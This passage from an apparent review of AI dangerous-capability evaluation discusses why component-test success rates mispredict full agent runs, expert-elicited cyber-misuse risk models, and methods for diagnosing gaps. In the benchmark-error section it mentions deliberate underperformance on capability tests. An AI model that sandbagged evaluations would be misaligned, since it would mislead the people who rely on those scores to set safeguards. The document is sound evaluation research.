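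In the same data, multiplying GPT-5.5's three average rates from correct code gives a prediction of 33 percent, well above the 23 percent it achieved in full runs. Combining the results within each chain gives 24 percent. Most of the gap therefore came from multiplying averages, but an evaluator who had only the averages would have blamed the agent.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a broader review of 27 papers on agent evaluation, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that competence in separate skills does not reliably add up to success on whole tasks. In one travel-planning benchmark, GPT-4 produced a valid plan only 0.6 percent of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. But multiplying the success rates for individual constraints could also give a low figure, so this result doesn't show that such a prediction would have been too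 high. The review also favoured papers that analyse errors, so it was likely to find many errors.

### An error with no fixed sign

Product predictions were too low in the 2024 test and, for most combinations in ChainSWE, somewhat too high. Probability theory allows both. For two steps A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

where the covariance is positive if the two successes tend to occur in the same runs and negative if they tend to occur in different ones. If each step succeeds half the time, the product is 25 percent, but the true rate can be anything from 0 to 50 percent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make a related point about confidence estimates: even if the estimate for every step is perfectly calibrated, their product can be too high or too low for the whole run. In real runs with four models, they found that errors at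 different steps were indeed linked.

Multiplying stage success rates can mispredict full runs even when each stage starts from a checkpoint. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives an example in which one hidden factor decides a whole run. Suppose an agent adopts a good plan in one run out of ten, and a task has two milestones that it always passes with a good plan and never passes without one. If the agent chooses its plan afresh in every checkpoint test, it passes each milestone 10 percent of the time, and the product is 1 percent, but full runs succeed 10 percent of the time.

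Recovery from errors also raises full-run success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run in which each step may introduce an error, which the agent may then repair or which may become fatal. With a 3 percent chance of a new error per step, only 22 percent of runs would survive 50 steps if every error ended the run immediately. If an existing error instead has a 5 percent chance per step of becoming fatal and the agent has a 50 percent chance of repairing it, 88 percent survive. Evaluators who score each step on the first try would miss these repairs. But errors can also lead to more errors. The paper cites an older coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time overall, but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit.

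Component tests can also be easier than the real work. *Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 57 problems in scientific imaging, such as reconstructing a medical scan from raw measurements. In the single-function tests, a model gets an expert's plan, a description of the function it has to write and the test its code must pass. In a full run, it has to devise the plan and the program's structure itself. Chen and colleagues found that models had trouble fitting the parts of a program together, which single-function tests can't reveal.

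Evaluators therefore can't treat a product prediction as a reliable upper or lower bound. *FORTIS* described its product as an optimistic upper bound, yet full runs exceeded the estimate on all ten tasks in the 2024 test. In most of the ChainSWE combinations, full runs fell below the product. Opposite errors can also cancel. If inherited mistakes halve the success rate and alternative routes double it, the prediction will look accurate until a new model avoids the mistakes, and then it will be half the actual rate.

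Repeated attempts add another uncertainty. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* uses the early Gemini models that failed all ten tests at each of four milestones, and calculates how many further attempts at single milestones would keep the chance of completing the task below 1 percent. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, a simple bound supports a limit of 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the limit is ten. Both limits rest on the same forty failures, so evaluators have to learn from the pathway itself how much progress a failure erases. Full runs that allow retries are a direct way to do so.

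For software projects, evaluators can often afford to give full runs the main weight. A complete SWE-Milestone evaluation costs about $500 with a leading model of early 2026, and most ChainSWE chains cost a few dollars or less. The case for relying on full runs is weaker when success is very rare, because evaluators may see only failures, and when each run needs people in a laboratory.

### What a correction would have to show

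Defenders of component tests can reply that an error does no harm if evaluators have measured it and it stays the same. The error only needs to be predictable on the pathway the evaluators are testing, even if its sign differs on other pathways.

The decision determines how stable the error must be. Suppose the battery predicts 20 percent success, and the company will add safeguards if the true rate is above 12 percent. If past correction factors lie between 0.3 and 0.5, the corrected rate is between 6 and 10 percent and the decision is clear. If they lie between 0.5 and 2, the corrected rate could be from 10 to 40 percent, and the company needs full runs of this model.

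There is little evidence that the correction factor is stable across tasks. In the 2024 test, it ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 on nine tasks and was about 30 on the tenth. Part of this variation arises because success rates can't exceed 100 percent, so a prediction of 95 percent leaves almost no room for a factor above 1. Comparing odds instead of probabilities removes that ceiling, but the ratios still range from about 1.2 to 31. A correction learned on one task would have been badly wrong on some of the others. The test also used only one model per task, so it can't show whether each task's factor would have held for a different model.

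ChainSWE gives the reply better support. Averaged over the three context settings, the drop in bugs fixed ranged only from 36 to 42 percent across seven models from four companies. Whole-chain correction factors ranged from 0.71 to 0.97, but chance could produce that spread with so few chains. One shared correction might have worked reasonably well for all seven models. However, the drop per bug was much larger for the third bug in a chain than for the second, so evaluators could not assume that a correction from chains of three would hold for chains of ten.

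A shared correction looks less promising in SWE-Milestone. If every combination had scored 80 percent on separate milestones, the ratio of continuous to separate scores would have ranged from 0.17 to 0.48. GPT 5.2-Codex, a version specialised for coding, scored 13.46 percent in the continuous condition, while the general GPT 5.2 scored 23.30 percent. Deng and colleagues suggest that tuning a model for isolated coding tasks may not help with long projects. If so, a company could raise a model's component scores without raising its full-run success, and the old correction would then overestimate that success. The correction could also underestimate a model that had become better at repairing its own mistakes.

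To make the reply convincing, evaluators would need results from several models on the same pathway, including at least one much stronger than those used to set the correction. Some of those models should succeed rarely, because the correction is least certain at low success rates and the decision often depends on it there. The evaluators would then have to stop adjusting the correction and publish a predicted full-run success rate for the next model before doing the full runs. If the predictions held through several releases, evaluators would have good reason to trust the component tests between full runs. None of these benchmarks has yet been used to test a correction in this way.

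## The case for expert-built risk models where full runs are rarely possible

Every correction discussed so far needs at least a few full runs. For many of the worst harms, evaluators cannot do these runs, because a faithful run would break the law, endanger people or take so long that newer AI models would have replaced the one under test. A third view is that evaluators should then build a risk model of the whole path from capability to harm, ask experts to estimate the numbers that nobody can measure, and use benchmark scores as evidence for those estimates.

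Collecting such estimates in a structured way is called expert elicitation, which is unrelated to the elicitation that brings out an AI model's full ability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to nuclear safety, where the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 split a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. The paper also points out that engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, while a general-purpose AI model can contribute to harm in ways that nobody has listed.

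### From a benchmark score to a probability

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) reports a pilot study that tried the idea on a single step. In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large company, installs malware, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The scenario had six components: the number of such groups, the attempts each group makes per year, three success probabilities that each assume success at the earlier steps, and the damage from a successful attack. The experts estimated only the second probability, the chance that the group creates and deploys working malware. Professional forecasters had earlier put it at 25 percent without AI.

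The evidence came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Murray and colleagues picked five puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest puzzle an AI model could reliably solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to write down an estimate alone, discuss it in one of two groups, and revise it. The table shows the final estimates, in percent, of the five experts who answered for every puzzle.

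| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle solved | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28 | 25.5 | 27 |
| 42 minutes | 35 to 45 | 27 to 28 | 36 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32 to 45 | 30 | 35 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55 to 60 | 33 | 48 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70 to 75 | 38 | 58 |

Murray and colleagues summarised the results as a 30 to 35 percent chance of success with the AI models of early 2025, and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on Cybench was about 93 percent by July 2026, so only the higher range is still relevant to leading models.

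The experts' estimates for the hardest puzzle ranged from 38 to 75 percent. They had all seen the same benchmark result but disagreed about what it implied. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model this good at hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malware work involves handling many connected ones. A higher puzzle score would not settle this concern about the difficulty of integration. Murray and colleagues call the gap between a test result and its real-world meaning the inference gap, and they concluded that building more puzzles of the same kind would not narrow it.

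The five estimates are also less independent than they look. On the fourth puzzle, one member of Group A started at 40 percent and moved to 55 after a discussion with two colleagues who had started at 55 and 60. If the experts had been grouped differently, the average might have been different. The mean of 58 percent on the last puzzle also isn't close to any expert's opinion.

### From one probability to a yearly loss

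Two papers from December 2025 extend the method to complete attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the general procedure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage.

The modellers first choose a scenario, which fixes the attacker, the target and the type of attack. They then split the risk into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each successful attempt. To estimate the chance of success, they break the attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do in real intrusions. Its 14 tactics include gaining entry to a network.

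Next they estimate a baseline value for every number, assuming that AI gives attackers no real help. They base these estimates on crime statistics, incident reports and a specialist's review. Experts then estimate how each number would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty on Cybench or on BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws. For each estimate, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range.

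Getting these estimates from experts takes a lot of work. A scenario about ransomware attacks on small businesses had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, twice. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part covered only that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

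A Bayesian network combines these estimates. It is a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain quantity, arrows show which quantities depend on which others, and each node has a probability distribution for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. In these risk models, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the tactics and the other factors, and from there to the yearly loss. When evaluators enter a new AI model's scores, the network updates the estimates that depend on them.

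Because the experts gave ranges, the last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. In an invented example, one draw gives 100 criminal groups, 20 attempts each a year, a 5 percent chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success. That makes 100 successful attacks and a loss of $20 million a year. The spread of results across draws shows how uncertain the experts are about the average yearly loss.

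Each draw uses one expert's answers throughout, so a generally pessimistic expert's answers lower the estimate at every step, which can greatly change the result. If two experts disagreed on five successive steps as much as the pilot's experts did on the hardest puzzle, their estimates of the final success rate would differ by a factor of about 30.

The estimated risk was higher with late-2025 AI models than at baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts had given narrower ranges than the baseline ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They consider the risk models more useful for comparing options, such as which defences to strengthen first.

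### Where the product comes back

The 5 percent chance of success in the invented example would be the product of the chances of achieving each tactic. Murray and colleagues assume that an attacker either achieves a tactic or fails, and that failure at any included tactic ends the attack. They make the second assumption more plausible by leaving out tactics that an attack could succeed without. The overall chance is then the product prediction, with expert estimates in place of measured stage success rates.

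An expert-built model can still fail if it omits a route to success. Risk modellers often allow for this with a leak term, a small probability of success by some route outside the model. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they had not covered every route. Their network allows alternative techniques within a tactic, but no way around the tactic. In the 2024 test by Højmark and colleagues, unplanned routes of this kind made the milestone estimates too low on harmless tasks.

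A second problem is that experts estimate the success rate for each tactic assuming only that the attacker has achieved the previous one. This is enough if an attacker can't reach a tactic without passing all the earlier ones. But the expert then has to picture the attacks that get that far, which are unlikely to be typical. Under the published instructions, the simulated experts estimate the mean success rate "across all these varied attempts", so they could easily picture the typical attack instead.

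Suppose attackers achieve each of four tactics 90 percent of the time against the half of targets with weak defences, and 30 percent of the time against the other half. Overall, 33 percent of attacks succeed. Multiplying the average rate for each tactic, 60 percent, across all four gives only 13 percent. That estimate is too low because most of the attacks that get past the first tactic are against weak targets.

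Murray and colleagues reply that tying every tactic to a benchmark score captures some of this dependence, since a more capable AI model helps with several tactics at once. This accounts for differences between AI models but not between targets. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, partly because modelling the dependence is so laborious. Ten parameters have 45 pairs, and each pair might need its own estimate.

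### What could stand in for a full run

The checks reported in the December papers are mostly on the inputs. In one, Murray and colleagues changed three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent it to a specialist with a warning that some values might be false. The specialist objected to all three. They had cut one step's success rate from 90 to 25 percent, and the specialist replied that the step was unlikely to be much of an obstacle. They had raised the other two from 50 to 85 percent and from 70 to 90 percent, and the specialist said only that these looked a little high. So a forewarned reviewer can notice wrong numbers, at least when they are far off. The experiment did not test whether a reviewer would notice a missing step.

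Other fields usually check a model's final estimate against what happened. Insurers, for example, can test a flood-risk model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, note that no such record exists for catastrophic AI misuse, and that the purpose of the models is to prevent such a catastrophe. They suggest testing how much the result depends on each input and validating parts of the model separately. Both checks are worth doing, but a model can be stable and consistent and still give a wrong estimate.

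Records of ordinary cybercrime are the nearest thing to outcome data. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage does not rise, something in the model needs revision, but it is hard to tell what. Attackers seldom publicise their failures, victims can report only the attacks they detect, and databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped anyone exploit them. In the invented example above, a record of 100 successful attacks would match the prediction, but it would also match 50 groups with a 10 percent success rate, so a correct total is weak evidence that the success rate is correct.

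Incident records also become harder to interpret as AI spreads, because there may soon be few attacks without AI to compare against, and because attackers' tools and victims' defences are changing at the same time. The lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the baseline risk, but not on the risk with an AI model that did not exist in those years.

Uplift studies with human teams avoid most of these problems, because researchers see failures as well as successes and have a control group without AI. Murray and colleagues propose to publish their predictions before such studies begin, and expect this to be the least noisy check available. Such a study could measure the quantity that the pilot's experts disagreed about. But it is expensive, it covers only the AI model that the teams used, and researchers cannot recruit foreign intelligence agencies to attack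 real targets.

Evaluators can also do partial runs, in which a model or a team attempts several consecutive steps without a reset. If the success rate is much lower than the product of the risk model's probabilities for those steps, the steps may be harder to do in sequence than separately, or the estimates may be too optimistic. Partial runs can't validate the whole pathway because they leave out steps that are illegal or too dangerous to test.

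Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same method to biological weapons but decided that there was too little evidence to support a numerical estimate. Most existing tests measure knowledge, and the later, practical stages have no generally accepted AI evaluations. For now, the risk model is mainly useful in biology for showing which measurements are missing.

### When experts and benchmarks miss the same thing

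Experts who rely on benchmarks can still correct for some of what the benchmarks overlook, so the common objection that their judgement adds little is only partly true. In the pilot, Group B saw that puzzles leave out the connected problems of real work and lowered its estimates accordingly. But experts have little evidence to use where a benchmark contains nothing relevant. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the manipulation of people, which phishing depends on, so the experts had to extrapolate from skill at technical tasks.

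An error in the benchmark score itself would do more damage. If poor tools or deliberate underperformance lower the score, every estimate that depends on it will also be too low. Adding more experts would not help, since they would all start from the same score. Murray and colleagues say that this problem, if fully accounted for, could outweigh every other uncertainty in the model. Using AI models as simulated experts adds a further risk, which Jackson and colleagues call circularity, because these models resemble the ones under assessment and may share their weaknesses.

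Defenders reply that a risk model at least makes its assumptions explicit, so people can revise them one at a time. If better tools raise a benchmark score, evaluators update the node for that score and recalculate. If the model has one route with a 5 percent chance of success and someone discovers a second, independent route with the same chance, evaluators add a branch, and the chance that at least one route works rises to almost 10 percent. Critics can see and dispute each change, which is much harder to do with an expert's overall verdict that the risk is "low".

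This is a good reply for errors that somebody has found, but a weaker one for small errors that all the experts share. If each of ten factors multiplied together is 20 percent too low, the estimated loss will be about a tenth of the true one. Yet each error is smaller than the disagreement among the pilot's experts, so nobody would have a strong reason to revise any particular number. Evaluators have to test several factors together to find such errors.

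### The node that a validation run can update

A validation run can help estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, but it can't show how many criminals will try, how often they will try, or how much damage they will do.

In the invented example, suppose the experts are about as confident in the 5 percent success rate as they would be after seeing one success in 20 attempts. A successful validation run makes that two in 21, or 9.5 percent, and raises the estimated loss from $20 million to $38 million. A failed run makes it one in 21, or 4.8 percent, and lowers the estimated loss only to $19 million. These updates assume that the run resembles the attacks in the scenario and that attackers have the same AI model.

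If evaluators record how far the run got, they can also update their estimates for individual tactics. A run that fails at the third of five tactics counts as a success for the first two and a failure for the third, and provides no information about the last two.

Anterola and colleagues used full-run results in a risk model. In a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network, GPT-5.5 completed two of ten full runs and Claude Mythos Preview completed six. They used Claude Mythos Preview's 60 percent success rate for the matching type of attack in their model. They also report a product of stage estimates, 8.4 percent, but don't use it in their totals. Replacing 8.4 percent with 60 percent would multiply the estimated loss from that attack by about seven. That ratio is not a correction factor, because the stage estimates came from the December study's scenario of ransomware attacks on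 small businesses, while the runs tested the takeover of a network from a fixed starting point.

Even an accurate success rate would leave the total quite uncertain. In the December study, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Anterola and colleagues estimated the extra harm from AI-enabled cybercrime at $67.9 billion a year, using many inputs chosen for illustration. About 73 percent of that harm came from phishing and other low-skill crime, which the simulated network does not test.

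## What a mismatch between prediction and full run reveals

Whichever kind of evidence evaluators trust most, they will sometimes find that their full runs disagree with a component-based prediction. Peng and colleagues measure the disagreement with the residual:

residual = ln(predicted success / observed success)

In the invented four-stage example, the battery predicted 25.2 percent and two of 20 full runs succeeded. The residual is ln(0.252/0.10), or about 0.92. It carries the same information as the correction factor of 0.4, but predictions that are too high or too low by the same factor give residuals of the same size. A prediction twice the observed rate gives 0.69, and one half the observed rate gives −0.69.

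A positive residual means full runs succeeded less often than predicted. Either something in the unbroken run made the work harder, or the component tests left out some of the work. A negative residual means full runs succeeded more often than predicted, perhaps because the agent repaired its mistakes or found a way around a stage. A residual near zero means the predicted and observed success rates agree within the precision of the data, though opposite errors may have cancelled.

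The same residual can rest on very different evidence. Predicted and observed success rates of 80 and 32 percent give a residual of 0.92, and so do rates of 1 and 0.4 percent, but in the second case evaluators would need about 250 full runs for each success. If no full run succeeds, the residual is infinite. Peng and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to choose tasks with a predicted success rate well above zero where they can.

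Grading errors can also produce a gap. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which an AI reviewer disagreed with hand-written graders on 1.4 percent of runs and with graders reused from existing software tests on 32.4 percent. If the grader had missed one success in the invented example, the true residual would be 0.52 instead of 0.92. Evaluators should rule out grading errors before they look for other explanations.

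### Splitting the gap by stage

If evaluators can grade full runs at the same boundaries as the component tests, they can see where the gap appears. Let *q* be the success rate from a checkpoint, as before, and let *r* be the success rate at the same stage among full runs that got that far. When every stage is required and the order is fixed, the residual is a sum:

residual = ln(q₁/r₁) + ln(q₂/r₂) + ln(q₃/r₃) + ln(q₄/r₄)

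Suppose 18 of the 20 full runs in the example pass stage one, 14 pass stage two, five pass stage three and two pass stage four.

| Stage | Checkpoint rate | Full runs that reached it | Full runs that passed it | Full-run rate | Contribution to residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 18 | 14 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 14 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

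Nearly three quarters of the gap appears at stage three. The figure for stage four means little, because only five runs reached that stage and one more success would have made the figure negative.

A gap that appears at one stage may have begun at an earlier one. Suppose the agent saves its stage-two results in a form that passes the stage-two test but that stage three can't use. Stage two then adds almost nothing to the residual, and stage three looks like the weak point. If evaluators then studied stage three more closely, they would find that the agent does it well from a clean checkpoint. Only at stage one can they rule out an earlier cause, because the agent has no earlier work to inherit.

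### Why reading the record is not enough

Reading the records of failed runs is an unreliable way to decide what went wrong, whether a person or an AI model reads them. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that AI judges reach at best about 14 percent accuracy at naming the responsible step on Who&When, a benchmark of agent failures.

Someone who reads the record of a failed run accurately may still mistake a symptom of the failure for its cause. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark of very long software projects in which some agents condensed their history partway through a run. None of the 71 runs with condensed history passed, compared with 8.9 percent of the others. Condensing the history may have caused the failures, or it may have happened in runs that were already long and failing.

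Evaluators can test what caused a run to fail by going back to a point in the run, changing one thing and letting the agent continue. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark built on this idea. It uses 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, in which agents handled refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. A second model read each run and chose one action to replace. Canale and Soulis restored the state just before that action, made the replacement and let the original agent finish, repeating this five times. As a control, they did the same with the original action left in place. The score was the success rate with the replacement minus the rate with the original action, so the second model got no credit for runs that would have recovered on a fresh try.

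The best of 13 models raised success by 51.3 percentage points. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to change only the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so the most useful repair was often at an earlier step. A successful repair shows that the change was enough to make the run succeed, but it doesn't prove that the replaced action was the original cause of failure, because a later action can sometimes compensate for an earlier mistake.

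A run restored from a saved state may not continue as the original did. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored five copies of each state and had a fixed script continue from each copy. The copies always agreed with one another, but with a 20 percent tool-failure rate they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases. The saved states had omitted the position in the random number sequence, and saving it too removed every difference.

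The final grade was the same in all these cases, so checking only the final results would have missed the problem. Because the test involved no AI model, it can't show how much such differences would affect an agent. Still, it takes little effort to restore some runs without changing anything and compare them with the originals as a precaution.

### Seven causes and their tests

The table lists seven causes of mismatch that are likely to arise with a component battery, the evidence each tends to leave in the record, and a change that tests for it.

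| Possible cause | What the record shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Runs stall on work that no component test covers | Do that work for the agent, then add a separate test for it |
| Inherited errors | Earlier output passed its test but has a flaw that later work relies on | Repair the state and keep the history |
| Long history | The agent forgets facts, repeats work or contradicts itself, although its files are sound | Keep the state and shorten or reset the history |
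| Planning burden | The agent skips, merges or misorders stages that it can do when told to | Supply the plan and nothing else |
| Unequal budgets | Runs hit limits on time, tokens or attempts that the stage tests never reached | Give each stage the same budget in both settings, then match the totals |
| Unforeseen route | Successful runs skip a stage or fail its test | Block the route, or measure it as a separate branch |
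| Unused ability | The agent checks less or stops early with budget to spare | Ask for more effort, or require a minimum number of checks |

An unforeseen route makes the residual negative because the full run does better than predicted. The other causes usually make it positive, although a full run with a larger budget than the stage tests can also make it negative. Evaluators can often find budget limits and unforeseen routes in the existing records, so it makes sense to check those records before starting new runs.

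An ordinary checkpoint removes both inherited errors and long history, so evaluators have to vary the two separately to tell how much each lowers the success rate. In the example, stage three succeeds 70 percent of the time from a clean checkpoint and 36 percent in full runs. Suppose repairing the files while keeping the agent's history raises the full-run rate to 65 percent, but shortening the history while keeping the files as they are raises it only to 40 percent. Most of the drop would then come from errors in the files.

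These combinations can be unnatural. If evaluators edit a mistake out of the history but leave its effects in the files, the agent reads that it did the work correctly and then finds that it didn't. To measure the mistake's total effect, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend changing the history and the state together in a further set of runs, or going back to before the mistake.

Shortening a history also changes its content, which may be what affects the agent's behavior. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment with repeated social dilemmas in which researchers replaced rounds of an 80-round history with invented records of cooperation. The length stayed the same, but one model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9 to 97.4 percent. Replacing part of a history with harmless text of equal length is therefore a useful control. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) sorts such failures by whether the information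 the agent needed was missing, degraded, buried under other material or polluted by errors. Restoring one missing fact is a much more precise test than wiping the whole history.

The apparent source of earlier work also affects how often models correct its errors. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, researchers took wrong claims from models' own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory store. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A checkpoint that presents earlier work as somebody else's may therefore make errors easier to catch than they would be in a full run.

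### Correct inputs in a failed pipeline

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these tests to a long scientific task. The agents had to write software that turns raw video of fruit flies into a statistical test of whether activating certain neurons with light changes how the flies walk. The work had seven stages, from tracking the flies' bodies to the final statistics. Four combinations of model and agent software tried each stage separately. Two of them, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, also tried the whole pipeline. Each agent had three trials per task.

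Every agent solved some stages reliably, but none ever passed body tracking. The predicted success rate for the whole pipeline, which is the product of the stage success rates, is therefore zero, and all 12 full runs failed. The predicted and observed rates are both zero, so there is no residual. The full runs are informative only because Horstmann and colleagues also graded the stages inside them.

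The clearest example is keypoint tracking, which locates 21 points on each fly's body. On a scale where 1 is a pass, Claude Code averaged 1.38 when this was its only task and 0.70 when it was part of the full pipeline. Codex fell from 1.36 to 0.25. Horstmann and colleagues graded this stage on separate test data that did not depend on the agent's earlier work, so inherited errors can't explain the drop.

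The records suggest that the agents took less care in the full runs than in the separate tests. In the six full runs with detailed instructions, nearly half of the model files submitted for keypoint tracking and for a walking classifier broke the required format and could not be graded. The solutions were also simpler. Codex, for example, artificially varied its training images in every separate test of keypoint tracking, a standard way to make such software more robust, but not in the full runs. This looks like unused ability, but an agent with less time for each stage might take the same shortcuts. Only giving each stage the same budget in both settings would show which explanation is right.

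To test how much the need to plan added to the difficulty, Horstmann and colleagues gave the agents two versions of the full task. One gave only the raw data and the scientific goal, while the other also included instructions for all seven stages. Neither agent passed the final stage in any run of either version. With only the goal, the agents merged stages or replaced them with cruder ones, but having the full plan barely changed their final scores. Horstmann and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was carrying out the stages rather than working out what they were. That is plausible, but a run that fails at body tracking will fail with or without a plan, so the test could have missed an effect of planning.

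They then tested for inherited errors by feeding correct data into the software the agents had written in the full runs that included detailed instructions. With only the body tracking corrected, the final stage still failed in all six runs. With correct inputs from every earlier stage, it passed in two of Claude Code's three runs and one of Codex's three.

Several stages were broken, and repairing one does little while the others still fail. The first result alone might therefore have led evaluators to wrongly rule out body tracking as a cause. Evaluators who test for inherited errors should repair stages cumulatively as well as one at a time. With correct inputs, Codex's score on the final stage was about as good as when it did that stage separately, so its earlier stages seem to explain its failure there. Claude Code's score was still slightly lower than in the separate test, which suggests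 that its statistical code was also a little worse. With three runs each, neither conclusion is firm. The test also can't show whether an agent would have written better code if it had seen correct data while it worked, because the correct data went into finished software.

### Ability that the agent does not use

Some full runs fall short of the prediction because the agent puts less effort into each part of a large task than it would into the same part alone. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues designed an experiment to measure this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). In March and April 2025 they tested eight models, all long since surpassed, on tasks with three to five toy blocks, running each model 30 times per task and number of blocks.

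In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 percent. In the matching component test, it only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues took the errors from that test, added them to the true block heights, and calculated which two blocks a model with such errors would choose. They repeated this 10,000 times to get a component-based prediction of the tower's height.

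They called the result goal-directedness and defined it as

(actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

A goal-directedness of 1 means that the model did as well as its component results imply, even if it did badly in absolute terms. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres, the predicted height is 17.5 and the model's towers average 17. The simple ratio of observed to predicted height is 0.97, which looks nearly perfect, but goal-directedness is 0.8 because it subtracts the random height from both figures. This subtraction matters whenever an agent can get a decent result without skill.

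Most models did worse on some full tasks than their component scores predicted. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was the first part of a larger task. Everitt and colleagues found that the longer context did not explain the worse estimates. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but its towers stayed well below the predicted height. The shortfall also varied by part of the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out building plans about as well inside a larger task as separately, perhaps because building came last.

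Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a low score could also come from poor planning if a model doesn't see how the parts fit together. They read the records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although some tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. Some models may also have learned in training to keep their work short, so the measure can't show why a model does less than it could.

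There is similar evidence from a recent frontier model. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated problems into one prompt, using only problems that the model had solved alone in three out of three attempts. No answer depended on another, so neither inherited errors nor planning should have mattered much. Claude Opus 5's accuracy on difficult science questions still fell by about 7 percentage points when it got ten at a time, and the accuracy of smaller open models fell more.

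In the open models whose reasoning Li and colleagues could measure, the amount of reasoning per problem fell steadily as problems were added, even though nobody had limited it and nearly all the answers fitted easily within the maximum length. At the typical rate of decline, a problem in a group of ten got about 29 percent of the reasoning it would have got alone. Problems that needed long reasoning were affected most. A given model tended to fail the same problems whatever the size of the group, with a correlation of 0.81, but the correlation between different models was only 0.24, so a diagnosis for one model may not apply to another.

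### The same first steps in a longer task

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that an agent can do worse in a full run than in a component test, even on identical steps. The task was a chain of arithmetic in which each step multiplied the last result by one listed number and added another. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 followed by 24 more. In a pilot with 100 chains and eight runs of each at each length, the open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs and 573 of 800 long ones.

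Three further experiments with new chains confirmed the effect. On Qwen3-8B, the drop ranged from 9.5 to 14.0 percentage points. When the chain grew from 48 steps to 96 on a second open model, gpt-oss-20b, the drop over the first 48 steps was 31.5 points. In one Qwen3-8B experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8 percent when the task ended there and 13.4 percent when it continued to step 48.

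To find the cause, Zhao gave the models the longer lists of numbers but asked only for the first half of the results. For Qwen3-8B, most of the loss came from the longer lists, which added only 144 tokens to the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss, and having to produce more results also contributed. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate fell back to about the level of a short chain. That restart removed both the longer lists and the model's earlier reasoning, so it doesn't show which of them had raised the error rate.

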